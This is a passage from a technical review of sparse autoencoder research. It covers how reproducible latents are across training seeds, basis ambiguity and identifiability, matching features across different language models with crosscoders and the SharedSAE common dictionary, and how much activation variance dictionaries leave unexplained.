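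Counterpart agreement is too weak a test to show that two dictionaries have found the same feature. In one pair that passed, the latent trained on less data responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. In a pair with high cosine similarities, both latents responded to comparatives followed by words such as "than".

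The strict figures are hard to interpret without a benchmark, because even two dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens would not match completely. If such a pair shared 40% of its latents, 29% would be most of what is achievable. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same position number in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance. If so, runs with different seeds could agree less than the table suggests.

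More data does not seem to eliminate the disagreement between seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their GPT-2 dictionaries from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell, then leveled off at about 8%.

### One plane, two sets of axes

Two dictionaries can also disagree when both are correct. Suppose that a network represents some property in a plane, and that activations can point anywhere in it. One dictionary has latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the other has latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Strengths cannot be negative, so three directions are the fewest that can cover the plane. An activation of length 1 at an angle of 30° then has two exact descriptions:

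| Dictionary | Active latents | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0° and 120° | 1.15 and 0.58 |
| Second | 60° and 300° | 1.15 and 0.58 |

Both dictionaries can describe every activation in the plane exactly, with at most two active latents. But no latent in one is closer than 60° to any latent in the other, so the highest cosine is 0.5 and the shared fraction is zero. An actual encoder would only approximate the latents' exact strengths, because it computes each one from a single weighted sum, but it would do so equally well for both dictionaries.

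This kind of disagreement is called basis ambiguity, and how often it leaves latents unmatched depends on the number of dimensions. In a plane where each dictionary has four latents at right angles, rotating one set could put a latent at most 45° from its nearest counterpart, and the resulting cosine of 0.707 would just pass the threshold. In four dimensions, a set of perpendicular axes can be rotated so that every new axis is 60° from the nearest old one. Larger subspaces allow even larger angles.

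If unstable latents come from different choices of axes in a shared subspace, the subspace should reappear across runs even though the latents do not. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2. The unstable latents effectively occupied about 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also described another run's unstable latents well. This supports basis ambiguity, but a subspace of 450 dimensions is so large that it would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of a random direction.

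An artificial example gives clearer evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Even here, different choices of axes within the plane cannot fully explain the mismatch, because if each dictionary had 20 latents scattered around the plane, almost every one would have a counterpart within 45° in the other dictionary. So either few of the learned latents were in the plane, or many pointed partly out of it.

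### When matching should succeed

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries for the same activations will converge, apart from the order of their latents, if four conditions hold:

1. Both training runs minimize the same loss on the same distribution of activations.
2. There is enough data for the loss on the sample to approach the loss on the whole distribution.
3. Training comes close to the lowest loss that the sample allows.
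4. The lowest loss belongs to a single set of latents, and every clearly different set has a higher loss.

The last condition is *identifiability*, meaning that the data and the loss determine the answer. The plane fails this condition because both sets of axes are equally good. More data helps only with the second condition, so it cannot resolve a disagreement caused by any of the others.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what conditions on the activations would make the answer unique. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list. Any combination of up to 2K of these directions must stay clearly distinguishable from zero, so that different sparse sums cannot give the same activation. The three latents in the plane fail this requirement because adding them at equal strength gives zero. Every combination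 of K features must also occur, with strengths that vary enough to fill all the dimensions those features span.

Under these conditions, no dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than K active latents per input. A dictionary with the same number of latents and the same K must contain the same latents as the original, though possibly in a different order. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active latents on some inputs. Peng and colleagues call the features in the original dictionary atomic.

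The requirement about strengths helps to resolve a well-known objection. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colors and three shapes. As in the earlier example of big and small dogs and cats, a dictionary could have a latent for each property or one for each combination, such as "blue square". A sparsity penalty favors the combinations because they need one active latent instead of two, even though color and shape seem more basic. But one latent can replace two only if the strengths of "blue" and "square" are always in the same proportion. If they vary independently, a single "blue square" latent has the wrong proportions for most blue squares, and an exact reconstruction again needs two latents. Whether dictionaries should find basic properties therefore depends on how much the strengths of real features vary independently, which these studies do not measure directly.

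### Three explanations for the disagreement

#### There is no definite list

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a universal list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, and they argue that current dictionaries lack more than one of these properties. Larger dictionaries contained latents with no counterpart in smaller ones, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

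Many latents in large dictionaries could also be broken into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It split a latent for Einstein into directions associated with scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. This may show that the latent is not a basic unit, or only that directions for related things overlap, as one would expect of Einstein and other scientists.

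These findings count against the idea that any particular dictionary is canonical, but they do not rule out a definite list of features, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one exists. The strongest version of the claim that there is no such list is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 results, where about half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable, even though the random network had the same architecture and processed text in the same way. The agreement between dictionaries for the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on what the network learned. Automatic descriptions of latents could still score well for the random network, so a high-scoring description is not good evidence that a latent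 corresponds to a learned feature.

A latent that reappears across runs is a reproducible result of the training method, but researchers still have to show that the network uses it as a unit. If the sparsity penalty favors combinations such as "blue square", every run may learn the same combinations.

#### Training fails to find the list

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many separate low points. If so, better training methods should increase agreement without making reconstructions worse. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a similar idea by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and building a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Much more reproducible dictionaries of nearly equal quality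 therefore exist, but ordinary training with one seed does not find them. However, some of the selected latents became less reproducible during the further training, which suggests that the loss does not always favor stable latents.

Jedryszek and Crook instead changed the loss, adding a penalty on the squared size of the autoencoder's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of active latents that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents active at an L0 of 40, so the number of shared latents rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary dictionary with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same ones, but they did not test this.

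The theory of atomic features explains why dictionaries could differ even if a definite list of features exists. Peng and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a dictionary too small to hold the whole list should recover the most common features in its training data and add rarer ones as it grows. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, compared with at most 15% for the directions found by principal component analysis, which looks for directions of high variance.

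Peng and colleagues also predicted that general features which disappear as a dictionary grows should return as it grows further. In tests on word prefixes, places and species, dictionaries recovered every level of the hierarchy best at one of the two largest sizes, and some general features did disappear and return. This is good evidence that many latents do not depend on a particular dictionary size. It helps less in explaining differences between seeds, because two runs with the same data and size should recover the same common features. They might still differ in which rare features fill the last places in the dictionary. The low frequency of unstable latents in GPT-2 and their decline with width in layer 4 fit this account, but their increase in Pythia-160M does not.

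#### Only subspaces are definite

A third possibility is that the network determines certain subspaces but not the directions within them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that we should expect this for properties such as temperature, color or the day of the week, which Llama 3.1 8B represents along curved shapes in several dimensions. A dictionary can represent such a shape with a small group of latents that are all active together and span its subspace. It can also tile the shape, with each latent covering one region. Many groups and many tilings work equally well, so different seeds can produce different but valid dictionaries.

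Bhalla and colleagues prove that a small, fixed group of latents will represent the whole shape if the reconstruction is accurate, the dictionary contains k latents that span the shape's k-dimensional subspace, and no two latents in the dictionary have a cosine of 1/(2k − 1) or more. This limit is 1/3 for a plane and 1/7 for four dimensions. Dictionaries with many closely related latents exceed it. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two forms, in which some latents covered narrow regions and others overlapped redundantly. They therefore suggest looking for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, instead of interpreting latents one at a time.

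This explanation fits the reproducible subspaces in GPT-2, but the unstable latents there do not look much like temperature or color. Many responded to odd collections of word beginnings, such as "Rum", "mist" and "of". A dictionary with too few latents to give each rare word fragment its own may group these fragments differently in each run, which would also produce different latents within a shared subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that basis ambiguity causes every case of instability.

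The three explanations probably apply to different latents. A large part of GPT-2's dictionary is reproducible enough to treat as a definite list, at least for a given type of autoencoder. For the rest, training failure and basis ambiguity may both contribute, but the evidence for training failure from pooled dictionaries is stronger than the evidence for basis ambiguity from large shared subspaces.

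Agreement between seeds sets a practical limit on comparisons between models. If two dictionaries for one model share 42% of their latents, and dictionaries for two different models share 35% under the same rule, most of the mismatch could come from the autoencoders. Researchers can reduce this problem by training several dictionaries for each model and comparing only the latents that reappear.

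## Matching features across different language models

Researchers can compare two dictionaries for the same model by measuring the cosines between their directions. This doesn't work for different language models, because their activation spaces have unrelated axes and often different numbers of dimensions. Some researchers therefore train a separate dictionary for each model and pair latents that are active on the same text. Others train one dictionary on several models at once, so every latent already has a counterpart in each model.

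### Two copies of a small transformer

Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on each of two one-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. For every latent in the first dictionary, they found the latent in the second whose activations correlated with it best on the same text. The median of these correlations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way. Latents should match better than neurons if the two models spread the same features over different neurons. However, part of the gap probably arises because each latent had 4,096 candidate matches, while each neuron had only 512.

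Two latents with highly correlated activations respond to the same text, but they may have different effects. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect is roughly a list of logit weights, the amounts by which it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. For a pair of latents that respond to Arabic script, the activations correlated at 0.91 but the logit weights at only 0.23. Another pair responds to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Its activations correlated at 0.98, but its logit weights correlated negatively.

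The disagreement mattered little, because both "pone" latents strongly raise the score of the full stop that comes next and differ only on tokens that were implausible anyway. When Bricken and colleagues considered only each latent's effect on the token that actually followed, pairs with similar strengths also had similar effects.

Bricken and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture and training data, so they call the similarity between the models' features the most minimal version of universality. As evidence for a stronger version, they list latents that resemble features other researchers had found in different models, such as detectors for hexadecimal numbers and for text in capitals. These examples, like the curve detectors in image classifiers, show that some features recur but don't establish how many do.

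### Comparing the directions of paired latents

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) studied whether paired latents from models of different sizes and versions also have similarly arranged directions. For example, if the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model and far from the direction for "table", the same might be true in another model, even though its axes are different.

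Their method has six steps:

1. Run both models on the same text, and pair each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose strengths correlate with it best. This requires models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.
2. Remove pairs that respond strongly to punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding.
3. Keep only pairs whose latents have at least one token in common among the five that activate each of them most.
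4. Remove many-to-one pairs, in which several latents have the same partner.
5. List the decoder directions of the remaining pairs in the same order, and compare the two lists with SVCCA and RSA.
6. Repeat the comparison with the same latents paired at random.

| Models and layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | SVCCA, random pairs | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (layer 11) and Gemma 2 9B (layer 21) | 10–30% | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 |
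| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version (layer 12) | About 50% | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B (layer 25) | 7% | 0.30 | Not reported | Not reported |

Middle layers generally had the highest scores, and scores for the first layer were no better than chance. The RSA scores were much lower than the SVCCA scores but far above the random baseline of about 0.0004. Since only SVCCA ignores stretching, this suggests that a linear map relates the paired directions, but that the distances between directions in one model agree only weakly with those in the other.

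#### Whether the filters select for agreement

The filters remove most latents. In a comparison of layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, removing punctuation-like pairs left 8,170 of 32,768 latents, and removing many-to-one pairs left 4,796, or 15%. For layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B and layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, the final count was 3,553 of 16,384, or 22%.

The filters select for agreement, because they keep only pairs that respond to some of the same tokens. Suppose that two models share 20% of their features, arranged in exactly the same way, and that their other features are unrelated. If the filters removed all the unrelated features, the score would be 1, just as it would be if the models shared 90%. The score therefore does not measure how much two models have in common. Random pairing does not correct for this, because it shuffles the same filtered latents.

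The number of surviving pairs is not a good estimate of the overlap either, because some of the removed punctuation latents may represent shared features. Lan and colleagues suggest that a latent active on an exclamation mark may respond to the sentence before it, such as one about food, and that correlation could then pair it with the wrong partner. They tested this filter on two dictionaries for a single small model. Removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. The removed pairs therefore matched unusually badly, which could be due to poor pairing or to a real difference between the dictionaries.

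Lan and colleagues also used a small text sample, with only 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would be active about twice in this sample, so its best correlation could easily be a coincidence.

The filters do not guarantee a high score, however, because they use only activations and tokens, while the score compares directions. It is a real finding that latents with similar responses also have similarly arranged directions, but it may add little to what we already know from comparing whole representations. If a linear map turns one model's activations into the other's, as stitching experiments suggest, the same map should turn the direction of each well-paired latent into that of its partner.

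Lan and colleagues also compared dictionaries for Pythia-70M with dictionaries for a copy of the model with random weights. Only about 1% of pairs remained, with very low scores, so the agreement does not come from the text alone. But they trained these dictionaries on only 100 million tokens, compared with 8.2 billion in their main Pythia comparison. Even when they compared briefly trained dictionaries for the normal model with each other, only 2% to 4% of latents remained.

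Two of these dictionaries, trained on the same Pythia-70M with different seeds, had an average SVCCA of 0.376 on matching layers, about half the score of the two Gemma 2 models. The quality of the dictionaries can therefore affect the result more than the difference between the models. Lan and colleagues conclude that language models share some features and some relations between those features, but that sparse autoencoders do not capture these consistently.

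### Transformers and Mamba

The models compared so far are all transformers. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared transformers with Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. They trained sparse autoencoders on both and report that most features are similar. If this is right, much of the agreement between transformers does not depend on their architecture.

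Wang and colleagues also compared induction circuits, which continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting "Potter" after "Harry" because "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text. These circuits had a similar structure in Mamba and transformers, except that Mamba writes information about a token into its state at the next position, a delay that transformers don't show. Wang and colleagues named this difference the "Off-by-One motif". The similar structure is evidence that the two architectures use similar algorithms as well as similar features, though only for one simple behavior.

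Whether most latents match depends on the matching rule. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites the studies by Lan and Wang and their colleagues as examples of a method that pairs only a minority of latents. "Most" and "a minority" could both be fair descriptions. For instance, the median correlation in the one-layer transformers is 0.72, so most of their latents would match at a threshold of 0.7, but fewer than half would match at 0.8.

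### Crosscoders

Researchers can train one dictionary on several models instead of pairing latents afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version, the crosscoder, in 2024. A crosscoder combines the activations of all the models into one set of latent strengths. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each model, and each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activation from the shared strengths.

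Researchers usually use crosscoders to find differences between models, most often between a model and its fine-tuned version. A crosscoder's directions can have any length, unlike those in an ordinary dictionary. Researchers treat a latent as common to both models if its direction is about equally long in each, and as specific to one model if its direction has almost no length in the other.

This method can report differences that do not exist. The original crosscoder has an L1 penalty that multiplies each latent's strength by the total length of its directions. Suppose that a property contributes an amount of 1 to the activation in model A and 0.4 in model B, and that λ = 1. If the crosscoder reconstructs these contributions as u and v, the loss is

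(1 − u)² + u + (0.4 − v)² + v

The part with u is smallest at u = ½, which is the shrinkage described earlier. The part with v only grows as v rises from zero, so the best value is v = 0. The latent then appears specific to model A, even though model B represents the same property at 40% of the strength.

The penalty also doesn't favor shared latents. A latent with strength 1 and directions of length 1 in both models adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty. Two separate latents, each with strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in only one model, add 1 + 1 = 2. If the models respond to a property on slightly different tokens, two latents fit the activations better without increasing the penalty, so the crosscoder may make one shared property look like two model-specific ones.

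Minder, Dumas and colleagues described artifacts of this kind in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). A TopK rule avoids both biases in the examples above because it does not penalize strength, and it counts one common latent as one active latent and two specific latents as two. However, a rule that rewards common latents could instead make different models look alike.

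### One dictionary for four models

SharedSAE, published in September 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to build a common dictionary for unrelated language models. Ognev and colleagues trained it on four models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They used residual stream activations from about 85% of the way through each model, collected on English web text.

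The models split text into tokens differently, so one might have a single token for "1989" where another has "198" and "9". Ognev and colleagues extended each model's window of tokens until all four windows contained the same text, then used the activation at the last token of each window. In 93% of cases, one token per model was enough. This gave them about four million aligned positions.

The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time. The four models share only the list of latents. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so every latent has four directions, one per model. One latent responds to the word "free" in all four models.

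#### Joint and single-model selection

To choose the active latents, SharedSAE can combine the strengths from all the models or use those from only one. Simply adding the strengths would not work well, because the typical length of an activation differs between these models by a factor of about a thousand. SharedSAE therefore first rescales each model's list of strengths to length one. Here is an example with two models, four latents and two active latents:

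| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 3 |
| Model B | 0 | 800 | 360 | 480 | 2 and 4 |
| Sum | 3 | 800 | 364 | 480 | 2 and 4 |
| Model A, rescaled | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 and 3 |
| Model B, rescaled | 0 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 2 and 4 |
| Sum, rescaled | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.48 | 2 and 3 |

Without rescaling, joint selection would choose latents 2 and 4, the same as selecting for model B alone, and model A would have no active latents. With rescaling, joint selection chooses latents 2 and 3. Each model then uses its original strengths for these latents, which are 0 and 4 for model A and 800 and 360 for model B. Selecting for each model separately would give latents 1 and 3 for A and latents 2 and 4 for B, with none in common.

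During training, SharedSAE uses joint selection about half the time. Otherwise it picks one model at random, and the latents with that model's two largest strengths (128 in the real dictionary) are active for every model. Each decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activation from that model's strengths and, separately, from every other model's strengths, rescaled to adjust for the difference in size.

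#### Reconstruction

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with separate dictionaries of the same size for each model, and with three earlier ways of training a common dictionary: the crosscoder, the universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) and SPARC. USAE takes the feature strengths for each batch from one randomly chosen model and decodes them for all the models. SPARC is closer to SharedSAE, but it ignores the lengths of activations and does not balance the models' influence on which features are selected.

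| Method | Selection | Explained variance | Cross-model explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries | Single model | 0.831 | – |
| SharedSAE | Joint | 0.799 | 0.749 |
| SharedSAE | Single model | 0.803 | – |
| USAE | Single model | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| SPARC | Joint | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| SPARC | Single model | 0.613 | – |
| Crosscoder | All models together | 0.574 | – |

The figures are measured against the mean activation and averaged over the four models. Massive activations do not inflate them, because these models have none at the layers in question.

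Ognev and colleagues emphasize that SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the variance that separate dictionaries explain. The unexplained share rises from 16.9% to 19.7%, an increase of about a sixth. Loss recovered, with the mean activation as the baseline, falls only from 0.963 to 0.957, but the divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions from the reconstruction rises by about 20%.

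Cross-model reconstruction uses the latent strengths from one model to rebuild the activation of another. The figure of 0.749 is somewhat inflated because the joint selection also uses the target model, and the rescaling uses the size of the target's own strengths for each token. Ognev and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they selected the latents using only the source model and fixed the scale in advance. Average loss recovered was 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 when the target's own strengths were the source. But the divergence from the original predictions roughly doubled. One model's latents therefore contain most of the information another needs to predict text well, but they do not reproduce its exact predictions.

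#### Agreement between latents

Ognev and colleagues tested whether each latent in a dictionary shared by four models behaves alike in all of them. They let each model select latents on its own, then correlated each latent's activation strengths between models. The median correlation was 0.785, compared with 0.428 for separate dictionaries when each latent was paired with its best match in the other model.

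The same pairing procedure gave a median of 0.77 between two dictionaries trained from different seeds on one model, Qwen3, compared with 0.45 between different models on the same text. This suggests that the disagreement between seeds doesn't explain the whole mismatch between models. If the autoencoders were responsible for all of it, pairing should work about as well between two models as within one. The comparison involves only one pair of seeds for one model, but the gap is large.

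At a typical position, the four models had 59 of their 128 selected latents in common, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These 59 latents alone explained 0.725 of the variance, not far below the 0.803 for all 128. The 59 strongest latents in each model explained only slightly more, 0.746, so the common latents were mostly the strong ones. The weaker latents, which make up more than half of each selection, often differed between models.

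#### Attaching a new model

A common dictionary would save work if researchers could reuse its latents and their descriptions for later models. Ognev and colleagues tested this by freezing everything belonging to the original models and training only an encoder and a decoder for the new one.

They first trained dictionaries on three of the four models, then attached the fourth. When the new model alone selected the latents, the explained variance was 97% to 98% of that of a separate dictionary with a similar amount of training, and 94% to 96% of that of the fully trained separate dictionaries. The median correlation with the original models was 0.785, the same as when all four were trained together.

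The method also worked for models that differed more from the original four. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces ordinary attention with a different mechanism in three-quarters of its layers, reached an explained variance of 0.779. This required training in which the new model selected latents on its own. When the original models made every selection during training, it reached only 0.349 on its own. Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from another developer, and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B did about as well with the frozen dictionary as with separate ones.

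### From one dictionary to the same features

SharedSAE's training directly rewards common latents, so the fact that one dictionary can serve several models may be due more to the training than to features the models share. An ablation by Ognev and colleagues supports this concern. When they removed the requirement to reconstruct other models' activations, cross-model explained variance fell from 0.602 to 0.042, while the explained variance within each model barely changed. (Both figures come from an earlier setup with less data.) A common list of latents therefore doesn't make the latents interchangeable between models without that training requirement.

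Under joint selection, some of the correlation is automatic because the same latents are active in all models, so a high correlation can be misleading. SPARC's median correlation was 0.94 under joint selection but zero when each model selected latents alone. With SharedSAE, the models still selected similar latents alone, with a median correlation of 0.785. No information passes between the models in this single-model test, so the agreement has to come from what each model's activations contain.

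This rules out the simplest form of the objection, in which the selection rule alone creates the agreement. But training still shaped the encoders, since it included single-model selection and required each model's strengths to be useful for reconstructing the others. The test therefore shows that an encoder can learn to read the same latents from all four models, which is possible even if the models have different features.

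For example, suppose that model A has separate directions for French legal text, other French text and other legal text. Model B has only two directions, one for French and one for law, and represents French legal text as their sum. A dictionary with three latents can serve both:

| Text | Activation in A | Activation in B | Active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
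| Other French | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Other law | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | None |

The encoder for B can compute latent 1 by adding the two entries, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU, which gives a positive value only for French legal text. It computes latents 2 and 3 by subtracting one entry from the other. Only the right latent is then active in each model, the correlations between the models are perfect, and the dictionary explains all the variance in both, even though A has three features and B has two.

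The three latents' directions are perpendicular in A, but in B latent 1 has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others. Comparing how the directions are arranged is therefore a useful additional test, and Ognev and colleagues ran a version of it on the latents that all four models use. SVCCA was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and RSA was 0.31, compared with zero. The models agree on the arrangement more than chance would predict, but much less than they agree on when latents are active.

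#### Meaning and effect

Ognev and colleagues obtained labels for 90 latents separately in each of four models, using the text that most strongly activated the latent in that model. For 88 of the latents, all four labels described the same concept. But they had chosen most of the candidates partly for their high correlations between models, so this result does not show how often a typical latent has the same meaning across models. In a separate automated evaluation, only about 11% of the shared descriptions were clear enough to pass the quality threshold for a given model. With separate dictionaries, 4% to 10% passed.

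The effects of latents agreed less across models than their meanings did. Ognev and colleagues added a latent's direction to each model's activations and recorded the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19 for matched latents and zero for mismatched ones. The true agreement is probably higher, since the tokens for the same concept may be English in one model and Chinese in another. In another test, adding directions for topics such as geology made all four models write more about those topics. Adding directions for latents that detect particular words, such as the names of months, had no such effect in any model.

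Ognev and colleagues claim only partial agreement in function. This limit matters for universality because two models could both contain a property while only one uses it to make predictions. As with neurons, a stronger test would raise and lower a latent in each model on the same text and compare the effects on predictions. The earlier comparison of one-layer transformers came close to this test, but those models had the same architecture and data.

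#### Other sources of agreement

The agreement also held on Wikipedia text, which SharedSAE was not trained on, with a median correlation of 0.72. Ognev and colleagues infer that the agreement comes from the models and not from the text used to train the dictionary. That seems right, but overlap in the models' own training data could still explain it.

Attaching a language model with random weights would be another useful control. It would still receive the same tokens, so an encoder might read many word-detecting latents from it. High explained variance alone would not distinguish it from a trained model, since the dictionaries that Lan and colleagues trained on a random Pythia-70M explained 71% of the variance on average, compared with 75% for the normal model. If latents for grammar and topics matched only in trained models, the case that those features are learned and shared would be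 much stronger.

Model-specific features are hard to find with this method. Ognev and colleagues examined the latents that looked most specific to one model and found only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, to which no other model responded. But a latent shared by four models reduces the training loss more than one specific to a single model, so a dictionary of limited size tends to leave out model-specific features. Some of these features may therefore account for part of the 20% of the variance that SharedSAE does not explain.

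## How much variance dictionaries leave unexplained, and which features they miss

A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance in a model's activations could be missing almost none of the features, a fifth of them, or the great majority. Researchers therefore have to measure the two kinds of dark matter, missing features and unexplained variance, separately.

### Two kinds of dark matter

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah used the term "dark matter" for features that are too rare for a dictionary to find. Anthropic had recently trained a dictionary that found about 13 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. It had latents for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that the model has at least a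 hundred times as many features as the dictionary contained. He compared dictionaries to telescopes that show the brightest stars first, and warned that they might never find features below a certain frequency.

The estimate assumes that each place has its own feature. A model could instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for its name, type of business and location, which would leave far fewer features to find.

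Engels and colleagues call the activation variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained "dark matter". It includes variance from features the dictionary misses, errors in the strengths of known features, and any part of the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions.

A dictionary can miss many features and still explain almost all of the variance. Suppose a feature is present on one token in ten million and, when present, supplies 5% of the activation's squared distance from the mean. Its share of the total variance is then 0.05 × 0.0000001, or 5 parts in a billion. A million such features with perpendicular directions would account for 0.5%, so a dictionary that missed all of them could still explain 99.5% of the variance.

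| Missing features | Frequency of each | Missing features on an average token | Variance they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million tokens | 0.0000001 | 0.0000005% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million tokens | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion tokens | 1 | 5% |

The share of variance left unexplained depends on how many missing features are present on an average token, so even extremely rare features can add up to several percent if there are enough of them. Olah's estimate implies more than a billion features, which could account for a negligible share of the variance or a substantial part of what current dictionaries leave unexplained, depending on how often they occur.

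A dictionary can also leave variance unexplained without missing any features. If it had a latent for every feature but set every strength 30% too low, the error's length would be 30% of the activation's distance from the mean, leaving 0.3², or 9%, of the variance unexplained.

### Unexplained fractions of published dictionaries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, with an average of fewer than 300 latents active per token.

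Two large collections of dictionaries for openly available models have appeared since. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with up to about a million latents per dictionary. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, with up to 128,000 latents per dictionary. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries from both collections to study answers to medical questions, and give approximate errors for those they used. The table also includes the separate dictionaries that Ognev and colleagues trained for comparison with their common dictionary.

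| Model and layer | Latents | L0 | Unexplained | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | Under 300 | At most 35% | Variance | Templeton and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 85% depth | 32,768 | 128 | 16.2% | Variance, mean baseline | Ognev and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 85% depth | 32,768 | 128 | 19.3% | Variance, mean baseline | Ognev and colleagues |
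| OLMo-2-1B, 85% depth | 32,768 | 128 | 18.8% | Variance, mean baseline | Ognev and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-1B, 85% depth | 32,768 | 128 | 13.2% | Variance, mean baseline | Ognev and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B, four layers each | 16,384 | Between 10 and 150 | About 14% | "Reconstruction error" | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 31 of 36 | 65,536 | 100 | About 34% | "Reconstruction error" | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |

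The two figures labeled "reconstruction error" are directly comparable with the others only if they are fractions of variance. If they are instead ratios of the error's length to the activation's length, they have to be squared, which gives about 2% for the Gemma models and 12% for Qwen3-8B.

The high figure for Qwen3-8B may also be due more to how researchers used the dictionary than to the model. *Qwen-Scope* trained its Qwen3-8B dictionaries on the base model, while Fraile Navarro and colleagues applied one to the instruction-tuned version. The Qwen Team also removed activations with extreme norms, most of which occurred at the first token of a text, from the training data. A dictionary trained without such activations will probably reconstruct them badly. Gemma Scope 2, by contrast, includes dictionaries adapted to the instruction-tuned models.

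The table is not evidence of progress between 2024 and 2026 either. A dictionary with 32,768 latents explains more of the variance in Llama-3.2-1B's activations than a much larger one reportedly explained in Claude 3 Sonnet's, but the two models are very different. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error at a fixed L0, and that their error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows.

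Even within one model, the unexplained fraction depends on the layer and on the number of active latents (L0). *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports a range from 1% to 18% across the layers of a Gemma 2 model, measured against the mean, with the lowest values in layers 20 to 24 and the highest in layers 2 to 7. A value as low as 1% is a reason to check whether a single direction dominates the variance, as it does in the models Delisle and Tan examined. For Pythia-1.4B, ordinary dictionaries in *ReSAE* (2026) left between 10% and 18% unexplained, depending on L0.

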